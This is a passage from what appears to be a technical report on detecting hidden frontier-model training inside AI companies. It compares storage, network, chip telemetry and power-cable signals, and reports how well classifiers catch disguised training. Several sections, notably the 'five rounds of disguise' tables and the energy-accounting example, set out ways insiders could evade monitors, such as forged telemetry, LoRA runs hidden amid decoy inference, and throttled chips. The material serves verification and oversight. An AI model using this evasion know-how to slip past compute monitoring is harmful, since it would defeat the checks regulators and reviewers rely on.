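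Checkpoint writes are large enough to stand out. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, identifies checkpoints as periods when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB per second. VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* describes a run with 800 billion parameters in which a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to copy. Faster storage shortens the burst. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under ten seconds. Several terabytes written within a minute would still be hard to overlook.

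Reading the training data leaves a much fainter trace. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the cluster read 64 MiB of text every 2.5 seconds, or about 27 MB per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, would average only 17 MB per second over 90 days. One ordinary hard drive could supply that, so a verifier shouldn't expect to detect text training from its storage reads. Training on images and video would involve reading far more data.

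Serving mostly reads from storage. Each new copy of the example model loads 140 GB of weights, then writes little apart from logs and, in some systems, cache. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) notes that a service offering many models may keep swapping them in and out of memory, causing repeated bursts of reading. Inference can also write heavily. StorageReview reports that a 2026 storage benchmark includes an inference test that keeps the token cache on storage. The volume of traffic alone could therefore mislead a verifier, but a cluster declared as serving has no obvious reason to write terabytes at regular intervals.

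Ordinary engineering can weaken the pattern even when nobody is trying to hide it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes writing checkpoints in the background while training continued, which slowed training only slightly. Some systems save most checkpoints on drives inside each server and copy only some of them to shared storage, where a monitor would see them. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only a few layers at a time, and in post-training it cut total checkpoint storage by up to 22.6 times compared with another space-saving method.

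Insiders could also save less often, but on a large cluster they would lose a lot of work to faults. If faults stopped a run every three hours on average, a job that saved once a day would have about one chance in 3,000 of getting through a day without losing work. Saved training state has to be stored somewhere, so an internal reviewer can look for it in files as well as traffic. Inference has no use for optimiser state, so finding it among a serving cluster's files would be strong evidence of training. An experiment on a model with one billion parameters should write checkpoints of about 14 GB. If it writes checkpoints of 7 TB, the model is probably 500 times larger than labelled.

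## How the machines in a training run communicate

A frontier model is too large for one machine to train, so thousands of accelerators have to exchange data throughout the run. This data crosses cables and switches that the people running the job may not control. It can also travel separately from checkpoints and training data. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 63-machine cluster in which the accelerators, the storage system and the management software each have their own physical network. A verifier watching the accelerators' network there would see little besides the exchanges that training needs.

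### Dividing a model among chips

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. The groups then combine their gradients.

One copy of a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers also split each copy across chips. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside each layer among several chips, which have to combine their partial results before continuing. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, and each chip passes its activations to the next. Some models have layers with many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts these experts on different chips, so a token's activations have to travel to the chosen experts and back.

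*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works out what data each method moves when eight GPUs train a small model of about 128 million parameters in batches of 32,768 tokens.

| Method | What the chips exchange | Amount in the example | Also in inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | 256 MB per optimiser step | No |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | 50 MB, four times per layer | Yes, twice per layer |
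| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between blocks of layers | 50 MB forward and 50 MB back | Yes, forward only |
| Expert parallelism | Activations sent to experts and back | 44 MB per chip, four times per layer | Yes, twice per layer |

The last column follows from the point in *RAPID-LLM* (2025) that inference largely repeats the communication of the forward pass. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism all move data during that pass, so a serving cluster produces the same kinds of traffic. Data parallelism moves nothing between copies until the backward pass, and inference has no backward pass. A company might serve a model from a thousand copies, but each request goes to one copy and requires no communication with the other 999. In synchronous training, where every copy has the same weights at every step, no copy can start the next step until it has the combined gradients of all the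 others.

The gradient exchange can be a small part of a training run's total traffic. *UB-Mesh* (2025), which proposes a network design for AI data centres, attributes about 97% of training traffic to tensor parallelism and a related method for splitting long texts. Most of that traffic stays among neighbouring chips. Inference produces this kind of traffic too, so a verifier would do better to measure what passes between copies of the model than to measure only the total volume.

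### The cost of combining gradients

Combining the gradients and returning the result to every copy is an operation called all-reduce. A common method arranges the k copies in a ring and cuts each copy's gradients into k equal pieces. In the first phase, each copy sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After k − 1 transfers, each copy holds the finished total for one piece. In the second phase, the finished pieces go round the ring in another k − 1 transfers until every copy has all of them. Each transfer carries 1/k of the gradients, so for gradients of size G, each copy sends

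2 × (k − 1)/k × G

The example model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of 16-bit gradients. With 64 copies, that gives:

2 × 63/64 × 140 GB ≈ 276 GB per copy per step
276 GB ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 28 GB per second

The second line assumes a step takes ten seconds. Each copy also receives as much as it sends. Adding more copies hardly changes these figures, because the amount per copy approaches but never exceeds 280 GB. Some systems save memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip and collecting the rest when needed. Avesani and colleagues put their traffic at about 1.5 times the ordinary amount, which would be about 41 GB per second here. Engineers can reduce the rate by processing more data between updates, or by using training methods designed for slow connections.

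Sending text takes far less bandwidth than the training example does. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000, so a million tokens per second comes to 2.1 MB per second. Each of the 64 copies in the training example sends about 13,000 times as much.

### Traffic measured in training clusters

Measurements from real runs show a very regular pattern. In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) recorded the communication of up to 2,048 H100s while they trained Nemotron-4, an Nvidia language model. The researchers used a logging tool that comes with Nvidia's communication library and records the type, size and duration of an exchange, as well as how many chips and machines took part.

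The largest run trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips. Each copy of the model occupied 64 chips, so there were 32 copies. The main exchange of gradients and weights between machines took place in groups of 32 chips on 32 different machines, so someone reading the logs could work out the number of copies without seeing the training code. They could also work out the size of the job, because a few very small messages went to all 2,048 chips at once. A handful of group sizes and message sizes accounted for nearly all the exchanges. A reviewer who found this pattern on a cluster declared as an inference cluster would have good reason to ask what the cluster was being used for.

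In that run, 70.4% of the recorded bytes passed between machines, which is hard to reconcile with the figure from *UB-Mesh*. The models and hardware differ, and the logging tool records only a sample of exchanges, so neither figure is a safe norm for training runs. The pattern of communication groups is better evidence because it follows from how engineers divided the model.

The timing is regular too. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements from training a 145-billion-parameter model. Bursts of traffic alternated with pauses for computation, and blocks of the same length repeated throughout. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found that traffic in traces from real training was in a steady state 98.82% of the time. It attributes this to the exchange of gradients or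 weights at fixed intervals along the same paths.

An observer may be able to see the bursts without the company's logs. Avesani and colleagues trained a small model on seven machines with one GPU each and captured the network traffic with tcpdump, a standard tool for recording packets. They could pick out each exchange of gradients in the recordings. With all seven machines in use, the exchange took 340 milliseconds of a 1,390-millisecond step. Their links ran at only 10 gigabits (Gb) per second, so the share would differ on a modern cluster. They note that packet capture works on some of the networks between machines, but that the links between chips inside a machine are much harder to inspect.

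Jia and colleagues found that logging slowed training by less than 2%, so a company could leave it on everywhere. But the logger runs inside the job's own software, and insiders who control the job could switch it off or edit its output. Counters on network ports are a more independent source, and the operators in *From Detection to Recovery* already used them to look for faults. If the company rents its chips, the supplier may hold those counters where the insiders can't access them.

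### Serving clusters that move as much data as training

Many companies now run prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on different machines. *ARK* (2026) calls this arrangement common practice and lists Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot among the services that use it. After reading a prompt, the prefill machine has to send its cache of results to the decode machine, so a verifier can no longer assume that the machines in a serving cluster exchange little besides text.

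These caches are large. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly a server with eight H200 accelerators produced cache from prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate depended heavily on the model's design:

| Model | Design | Cache produced by eight chips |
|---|---|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Conventional | 60 Gb per second |
| Qwen3-235B | Conventional | 33 Gb per second |
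| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 8.3 Gb per second |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 4.7 Gb per second |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | 3.9 Gb per second |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 2.6 Gb per second |

The hybrid models store results for every token in only some of their layers, so their caches are much smaller. For 512 prefill chips, the data rate is 3.8 terabits per second with MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 gigabits per second with the hybrid Ring-2.5-1T.

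Programming assistants can produce even more traffic. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, studied sessions in which a model repeatedly runs a tool and reads the result. A typical turn adds about 1,100 tokens to a context of 67,000. If a different machine generates the next answer, the cache for the whole context has to move, although the prefill machine processes only the new tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimate from prefill times measured on four H100s that this requires a median of 28.6 GB per second from each H100 while it processes the turn. In a week of Alibaba production data from one application, moving the cache typically took slightly longer than processing the prompt.

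The figure of 28.6 GB per second is for a single chip, while the 28 GB per second in the all-reduce example is for a whole copy of the model. If the 64 copies ran on 1,024 chips, each copy would have 16 chips, and each chip would send an average of 1.7 GB of gradient data per second. The prefill chips running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 0.9 GB per second each. Honest serving can therefore load the network between machines about as heavily as gradient exchange does, and far more heavily in bursts. An alarm set to go off above a certain traffic volume would either miss training or keep flagging customers' requests.

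Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out partly by their traffic. Where inference runs prefill and decode on separate machines, telling it from training now depends much more on the pattern of traffic than on its amount. Each prefill machine sends a cache one way to a decode machine, and the size of the cache depends on the length of the prompt. The pairs also keep changing, because serving software commonly sends work to whichever decode machine is least busy. In Alibaba's data, Yoon and Yu found that the least busy machine in a group changed from one five-minute period to the next 42% of the time. In training, the same groups of machines exchange equal amounts of data in both directions at every step, for weeks.

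Serving traffic should also match other records. *ARK* notes that the destination, size and starting time of each cache transfer are fixed as soon as the prefill machine finishes. Serving software could log all three, and a reviewer could compare the log with customers' requests and the port counters. Gigabytes that passed between two machines without a matching request would need another explanation, which might be innocent. Machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning receive new weights from time to time, and expert parallelism makes chips within one served copy of a model exchange data in both directions. The reviewer therefore has to know how many chips a copy is supposed to occupy before concluding that two copies are exchanging data.

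None of these studies gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The researchers wanted to make training and serving faster, and nobody in their experiments was trying to hide anything. Their measurements suggest that ordinary training looks different from ordinary serving on the network, but they are little help in recognizing disguised training. Baker and colleagues propose going further, with devices that intercept the data itself and check it against the declared work.

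### Groups of chips with slow links between them

A company could also make gradient exchange impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The idea grew out of earlier "fixed set" proposals, in which chips would leave the factory able to communicate quickly only with a set group of others. Scher and Thiergart's version uses ordinary chips and special networking equipment, so it could apply to existing clusters.

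Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100s per copy of the model. Each copy has to send about 810 GB of gradients per step and receive as much back. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each copy's link has to carry 131 GB per second each way. That assumes a central server adds up the gradients. If the copies passed them around a ring instead, the link would need to carry nearly twice as much. If the same 128 chips only read prompts, they would take in about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, a second. Exchanging gradients therefore needs about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of receiving prompts.

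To be cautious, Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could train by sending a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second, which would slow even that run by a factor of about 100 while letting text through. At that limit, an ordinary exchange of Llama's gradients would take 75 days.

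Splitting the layers among pods wouldn't get around the limit. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pipeline across 128 pods could train on only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the activations a hundredfold. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the 38,000-chip run, a single isolated pod of 128 H100s would need about 73 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In 90 days it could still perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than enough to secretly alter a copy of an existing model.

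An inspector can check all this without seeing code, weights or data. The equipment would have a physical switch with a slow and a fast position, and inspectors would use security cameras and surprise visits to confirm that nobody had flipped the switch or added a cable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each pod may also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training. They rate the scheme as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years.

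They are less confident about identifying training from a chip's power use or activity, because a capable operator could probably fake those readings without slowing the work much. Faking a slow link is much harder because the operator would need a second connection that inspectors failed to find, which changes to the job's software could not create.

The limit would interfere with a lot of permitted work. Loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 75 days under it, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a model's gradients take up as much space as its weights, so somebody would have to check what crossed the link while it was open. Pods that generate images, audio or video might need to send more than the limit allows. Even a text pod would reach the limit if it processed prompts 50% faster than in the example, unless it compressed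 its tokens.

Using separate machines for prefill and decode causes a newer problem, because the cache has to move between them. By Yoon and Yu's figures, the cache for a 64,000-token context in Llama 3.1 70B is about 21 GB. At 1 megabit per second, it would take almost two days to arrive. A company could keep both kinds of machine inside the same pod, where the links are fast, but then it could not send each request to any free decode machine. It also could not share stored caches across a large cluster, as some serving systems now do.

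Changes in training methods are the greater threat to the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites DeepMind research in which distributed training reached comparable performance with a hundredth of the bandwidth it had previously needed. The paper predicts that fixed sets will bring modest near-term benefits, which may shrink quickly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will close the gap between gradients and text, but they accept that the limit might have to change as methods improve.

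They also describe a change that would make the limit ineffective, whatever speed it was set at. If most of the computing behind a new model went into generating synthetic data, the pods could do that work over slow links, because it produces only text. Only the final training would need fast connections, and it might be small enough to fit among a company's ordinary experiments. Reinforcement learning has already brought part of this change, because it relies heavily on inference.

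Inside an AI company, slow links would be most useful against insiders who control the software, because an administrator who can relabel a job remotely would still need physical access to move a cable. But the company could no longer reassign those chips between serving and training whenever demand changed. It might accept that limit for chips it expects to use only for serving text. A verifier looking for enough spare hours to train a frontier model from scratch could then exclude those chips from the search, provided the switches stayed in the slow position.

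## Classifying jobs from chip telemetry

Every recent Nvidia GPU reports its own power draw, temperature and memory use. Data centres often collect these readings already, so a verifier could try to use them to recognise training without inspecting code, memory or cables.

Researchers first tried to classify jobs from telemetry to help run computing centres better. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), a collection of monitoring logs from a cluster at MIT, was meant partly to help detect policy violations. Tang, Chen and colleagues used 3,430 labelled jobs from those logs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). Their best program identified which of 26 neural networks a job was running with up to 93% accuracy, using about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors. But all the jobs were training jobs, so the result doesn't show whether telemetry can separate training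 from inference. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers could probably separate the two with data they already held, but left open whether customers could evade this. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published tests of both such a classifier and ways to evade it.

### From readings to a verdict

Their classifier reads nine counters once a second through NVML, Nvidia's software library for monitoring its GPUs. Two measure the share of time that the chip's processors and its memory were busy. The others measure memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the GPU's connection to its host computer.

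GPU utilisation and power readings are coarse measurements. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one piece of code was running on the chip, so a GPU can report 100% while most of its circuits are idle. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found an error of about 5% in their power readings. On the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, the sensor sampled power for only a quarter of the running time, and power could be very different during the rest.

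One reading a second is also too slow for some training runs, because it can directly show only cycles longer than two seconds. It would show the 6.2-second step of Llama 3.1 405B, but for a run with steps of about a second, the classifier would have to rely on slower changes, such as pauses for checkpoints.

More detailed counters exist, but reading them can slow a job greatly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used them to check whether a served model was the size its operator claimed. Its code (sept-usc's *Wave*) collects them with Nsight Compute, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a debugging tool that Nvidia never designed for continuous monitoring. They put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. Reading the nine NVML counters doesn't measurably slow a job.

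The software next divides the readings into overlapping windows. In the main test, each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 15 seconds. The software calculates 166 features from the 270 numbers in each window. Of these, 117 are basic statistics such as the average, spread and highest value, with 13 for each counter. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, or how closely utilisation, power and memory use match their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. A strong match at ten seconds and a weak one at five would suggest a ten-second cycle. The remaining features include ratios between counters, the rate at which memory fills and the share of time the chip is idle.

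A random forest uses the features to estimate the probability that the window came from a training job. It combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. Software builds the trees from labelled examples, using a different random selection for each tree so that they don't all make the same mistakes. The verifier decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more training but also causes more false alarms.

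Rahman and Tajdari's deployed version uses two forests. The first separates AI work from everything else, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. The second separates training from inference using only patterns of change, not the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on the model and the chip, and an operator can imitate them. The second forest matters most at an AI company, because almost everything the company runs is AI work.

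### Results on nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, averaging about five minutes, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other work or idle chips for 185. Nearly half the training runs (421) were disguised.

Across the whole collection, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that came from training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When Rahman and Tajdari used only ordinary work and tested the classifier on a workload it had not been trained on, average accuracy was 97.6%.

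The classifier also transferred well to unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was 99.4% in the paper's text and 99.8% in its table. Variety in the training data seems to matter a lot. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU was right more than 90% of the time on another, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

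The tests leave out much of what an AI company does. No run used more than eight GPUs, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. The largest model in the training runs had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but nobody has tested this classifier on one. The classifier has also been tested only on Nvidia chips, but Anthropic, for example, also trains and serves models on Amazon's and Google's chips.

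The workloads left out of the tests may be a bigger limitation than the lack of scale. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test serving for many users at once, which is the most obvious workload for insiders to declare if they are hiding a training run. The 3.06% false-alarm rate therefore comes from simpler inference jobs and non-AI work, and could be higher or lower on a real serving cluster. Their categories of training also don't include reinforcement learning, where a classifier could correctly label many of the chips as running inference while the job as a whole was training a model.

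### Five rounds of disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training, tested the existing classifier on them, and then retrained it. Once its training data included a disguise, the classifier always detected it. In a harder test, they retrained the classifier on ordinary jobs and all but one of the disguises, then tested it on the one left out. The table gives detection rates before retraining and in this harder test.

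| Round | Kind of disguise | Existing classifier | Retrained without this disguise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
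| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Average accuracy in the harder test was 92.2% across all 20 families of disguise, or 95.2% without the two families from round five. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, but that is the accuracy across the whole collection.) But the average is a poor guide to performance against an insider who can choose the best disguise. Accuracy was below 90% for five of the 20 families, and the lowest was 42.6%.

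That lowest figure was for training a LoRA adapter amid a lot of inference, which could alter an existing model but not create a new frontier one. When the attackers used the same knowledge of the classifier to disguise training of the full model, the classifier still detected 87.4% on average. The other weak result, 59.1%, was for training that kept the chip lightly loaded, which would take many more chip-hours on a large scale.

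Rahman and Tajdari describe round five as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. Inside a company, such access would be far less unusual, because the classifier would be part of the company's own code and the people hiding the run might be able to read it. An internal reviewer should therefore treat the round five results as the realistic case, unless someone independent of the suspects keeps the classifier out of their reach.

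The results for several GPUs are more encouraging for the verifier, because a frontier run must use many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results partly to the exchange of weights and gradients over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must detect the exchanges indirectly, perhaps from dips in power or utilisation. It isn't clear how well that would work in a cluster of thousands of chips with different connections between machines.

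Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts during four kinds of disguised training that kept its main processor busy. A company that already meters each server or rack could make the same comparison.

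These rates hold only if the telemetry is genuine, and an insider who controls the monitoring software could forge it. They also cover only disguises written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework. Rahman and Tajdari did not test custom low-level code, which could change a chip's behaviour more precisely and which engineers at a frontier company are unusually well qualified to write.

### Whether energy gives training away

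Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will be the hardest trace to remove, because operators can spread the extra energy of training over more time but can't avoid using it unless they stop updating the weights. The argument depends on the three-to-one ratio between training and inference, which holds only for a fixed number of tokens. The nine counters don't measure tokens, and an H100 running at its 700-watt limit uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour whether it is training or running inference. At 34% utilisation, an hour of one chip's computation would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.9 million tokens, or for the model to read about 8.6 million tokens during inference.

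The energy reading would still help if training made chips draw more power than inference does. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which it did. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) report from the same research that power peaks in training left about 3% of the available power unused, compared with about 21% for inference. They expect the gap to depend on the kind of inference, with live serving drawing less power on average and varying more, and offline inference running close to the chip's rated power.

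Other measurements support this. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) reports that GPUs generating answers for large batches of requests reached about 95% of their rated power. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, and found that power levelled off at the chip's limit in both. Beyond that, extra work took longer but drew no more power. An evaluation sweep or a synthetic data job could therefore use as much power as training for days at a time.

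The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't separate training from inference either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does.

Even an accurate count of tokens may not be enough, because inference energy per token can vary by much more than a factor of three. Wang and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when a server handled 256 requests at a time instead of one. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that, on the same model and GPU, the length of prompts and answers can produce even larger differences than the number of requests.

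The 70-billion-parameter model shows how large the effect can be. At the same 34% utilisation and 700 watts per chip:

training on one token: 6 × 70 × 10⁹ FLOP ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × 700 watts ≈ 0.9 joules

To write a single token for a single user, two H100s have to read all 140 GB of weights from memory, at 3.35 TB per second each. That takes 21 milliseconds. If each chip draws half its rated power meanwhile:

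writing one token: 0.021 seconds × 2 × 350 watts ≈ 15 joules

Writing a token in this inefficient way uses about 17 times as much energy as training on one, so insiders could account for the energy used to train on nearly 17 million tokens by falsely recording a million tokens as written one at a time. A reviewer would therefore need to know the number of tokens, how many requests the server was handling together and how long those requests were. The three-to-one ratio is more useful for jobs that mainly read long texts in large batches, because arithmetic is then the main limit in both training and inference.

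The classifier's success doesn't depend on the energy argument. The energy used in a 30-second window is the average power multiplied by 30 seconds, and the second forest doesn't receive the average power, so it has to use how the readings change over time. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, power rose and fell with each step and dropped almost to its idle level whenever the job saved a checkpoint. In continuous serving, power rose and fell as the chips alternated between processing prompts and generating answers, but without those deep drops.

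Inference can also have a regular rhythm. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, with answers of similar length, the requests started and finished together and the power pattern repeated with each new batch. Evaluation sweeps often consist of similar questions with similar answers, so they may be especially likely to cause false alarms.

### A few hidden runs among thousands of jobs

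A false-alarm rate of 3.06% can overwhelm a reviewer when hidden runs are rare. Suppose that a company's records list 20,000 jobs as inference and that five of them are really hidden training runs. If the rates for windows also applied to whole jobs, the classifier would produce:

false alarms: 19,995 × 3.06% ≈ 612
hidden runs detected: 5 × 98.9% ≈ 5

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but 62% of their runs were training. To have no more than five false alarms among the 20,000 jobs, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025%, or one job in 4,000.

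The rates for whole jobs could be better or worse than this. A job that runs for a day produces 5,760 windows, and at the published rate, one that involved no training would have about 176 false alarms. A sensible reviewer would therefore ignore isolated alarms and look for jobs in which most windows looked like training. That rule would remove nearly all the false alarms if mistakes fell at random, but they probably don't. Accuracy was already 98.15% with five-second windows and never exceeded 99.0% with windows of up to two minutes, which suggests that the classifier keeps getting some jobs wrong even with more data. The test runs lasted only about five minutes, so they can't show how accurate it would be over weeks.

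A company could measure the rates on its own jobs and retrain the classifier on them. It would have far more examples than Rahman and Tajdari did, including the serving and reinforcement learning that their tests lacked. But the labels would come from the records under suspicion. If a hidden run were labelled as inference, retraining could teach the classifier to accept it, so the examples should come from jobs whose code a reviewer has read.

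It also makes sense to start with the largest jobs, because a frontier run needs so many chip-hours. Suppose that the reviewer checks only the 40 largest jobs that the records list as inference, and that one of them is a hidden run:

false alarms: 39 × 3.06% ≈ 1
hidden runs detected: 1 × 98.9% ≈ 1

Two inquiries are easy to manage, but the chance of detecting the run would fall to about 43% if the insiders used the disguise that did best in round five. With only 40 jobs, the reviewer should probably examine the code and outputs of all of them and use the classifier to set the order. Telemetry is more useful for the thousands of smaller jobs that nobody has time to examine, provided the reviewer investigates only those with persistent alarms. It adds little for jobs that the records list as small experiments, since those are supposed to be training.

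## Electrical current measured at one accelerator

An insider who controls the monitoring software can forge a chip's telemetry but has much less influence over a sensor outside the machine. A probe clamped round an accelerator's supply cable needs no software on the chip and no cooperation from the people running the job. The telemetry classifier used one reading a second, but a probe can take millions, so it can record the separate phases of a single training step.

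### Reading a chip from its power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that fits round a cable without touching the conductor. When the current changes, its magnetic field changes and induces a voltage in the coil. Electronics convert this voltage into a record of the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil can't measure average power. Their coil responded only to fluctuations faster than 34 cycles a second.

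Training steps repeat about once a second, too slowly for the probe to record directly. They are still detectable because the fast fluctuations change in strength with each phase of the step. The fluctuations are fairly strong and even during the forward and backward passes, when the chip does dense arithmetic, and weaken sharply for a short time during the optimiser step.

The drop probably occurs because the optimiser step moves a lot of data but does very little arithmetic. For each weight, Adam reads the 32-bit weight, the gradient and two running averages, then writes the updated weight and averages, plus a 16-bit copy of the new weight. This moves 28 bytes for about a dozen operations, which is less than one operation per byte. At its peak speed, an H100 could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so most of its arithmetic circuits are idle. *NOVAK* (2026),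 which proposes a new optimiser, gives the example of an image model with 102 MB of weights, for which standard software moved about 1 GB of data per optimiser step.

Inference has no optimiser step, so a dip of this kind is good evidence of training. The signal also drops when a chip is idle, but what remains is mostly high-frequency noise, while the signal during an optimiser step is mostly low-frequency. The probe helps to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. Measuring the amount is a separate problem, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone gives only a weak bound on it.

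### Ordinary and disguised work on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current at a single Nvidia H200 NVL in five-second traces of about 49 million readings each. Their 930 ordinary traces cover 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They recorded each model ten times in each of four conditions: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up gradients from several batches before each update.

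Their classifier has the same two-stage design as Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features that describe the signal's shape rather than its size, such as how its strength is divided among frequencies and how often the chip goes quiet. It labelled 97% of traces correctly when tested on models it had not been trained on, whereas labelling every trace as training would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, 1/256 of the original rate, so recording equipment that costs much less might be enough.

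They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. The table gives detection rates for a classifier trained only on ordinary work and for one also trained on the other three disguises. The last column shows how much each disguise slowed training on the four models for which they report speeds.

| Kind of disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other disguises | Training speed lost |
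|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Splitting up the optimiser step | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals for the average across models, so the result for an individual model could fall outside them. Disguised LoRA was hardest to detect because the classifier's features summarise the whole trace, and a short optimiser step surrounded by inference hardly changes them. The added rule looks for the dip and checks that the remaining signal is mostly low-frequency. Gargiulo and Kulp calibrated it to cause no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings. On recordings left out of that calibration, it raised the false-alarm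 rate by 0.6 percentage points for the first classifier and 2.5 for the second. If a verifier recorded one chip continuously in five-second traces, the 2.5-point increase would mean 432 extra false alarms a day.

The other three disguises matter more for a new frontier model, because they apply to training all of its weights. The classifier detected at least 99% of each, even when its training data did not include that disguise. This is better than telemetry has achieved, and it took shorter recordings.

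The ordinary inference in these tests was much simpler than real serving because it only processed prompts, without generating tokens or handling a changing stream of requests. Every training trace also contained at least one complete optimiser step. A step of Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds, so some five-second recordings of such a run would contain no optimiser step. A verifier could avoid this by recording for longer.

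### Learning what the declared work looks like

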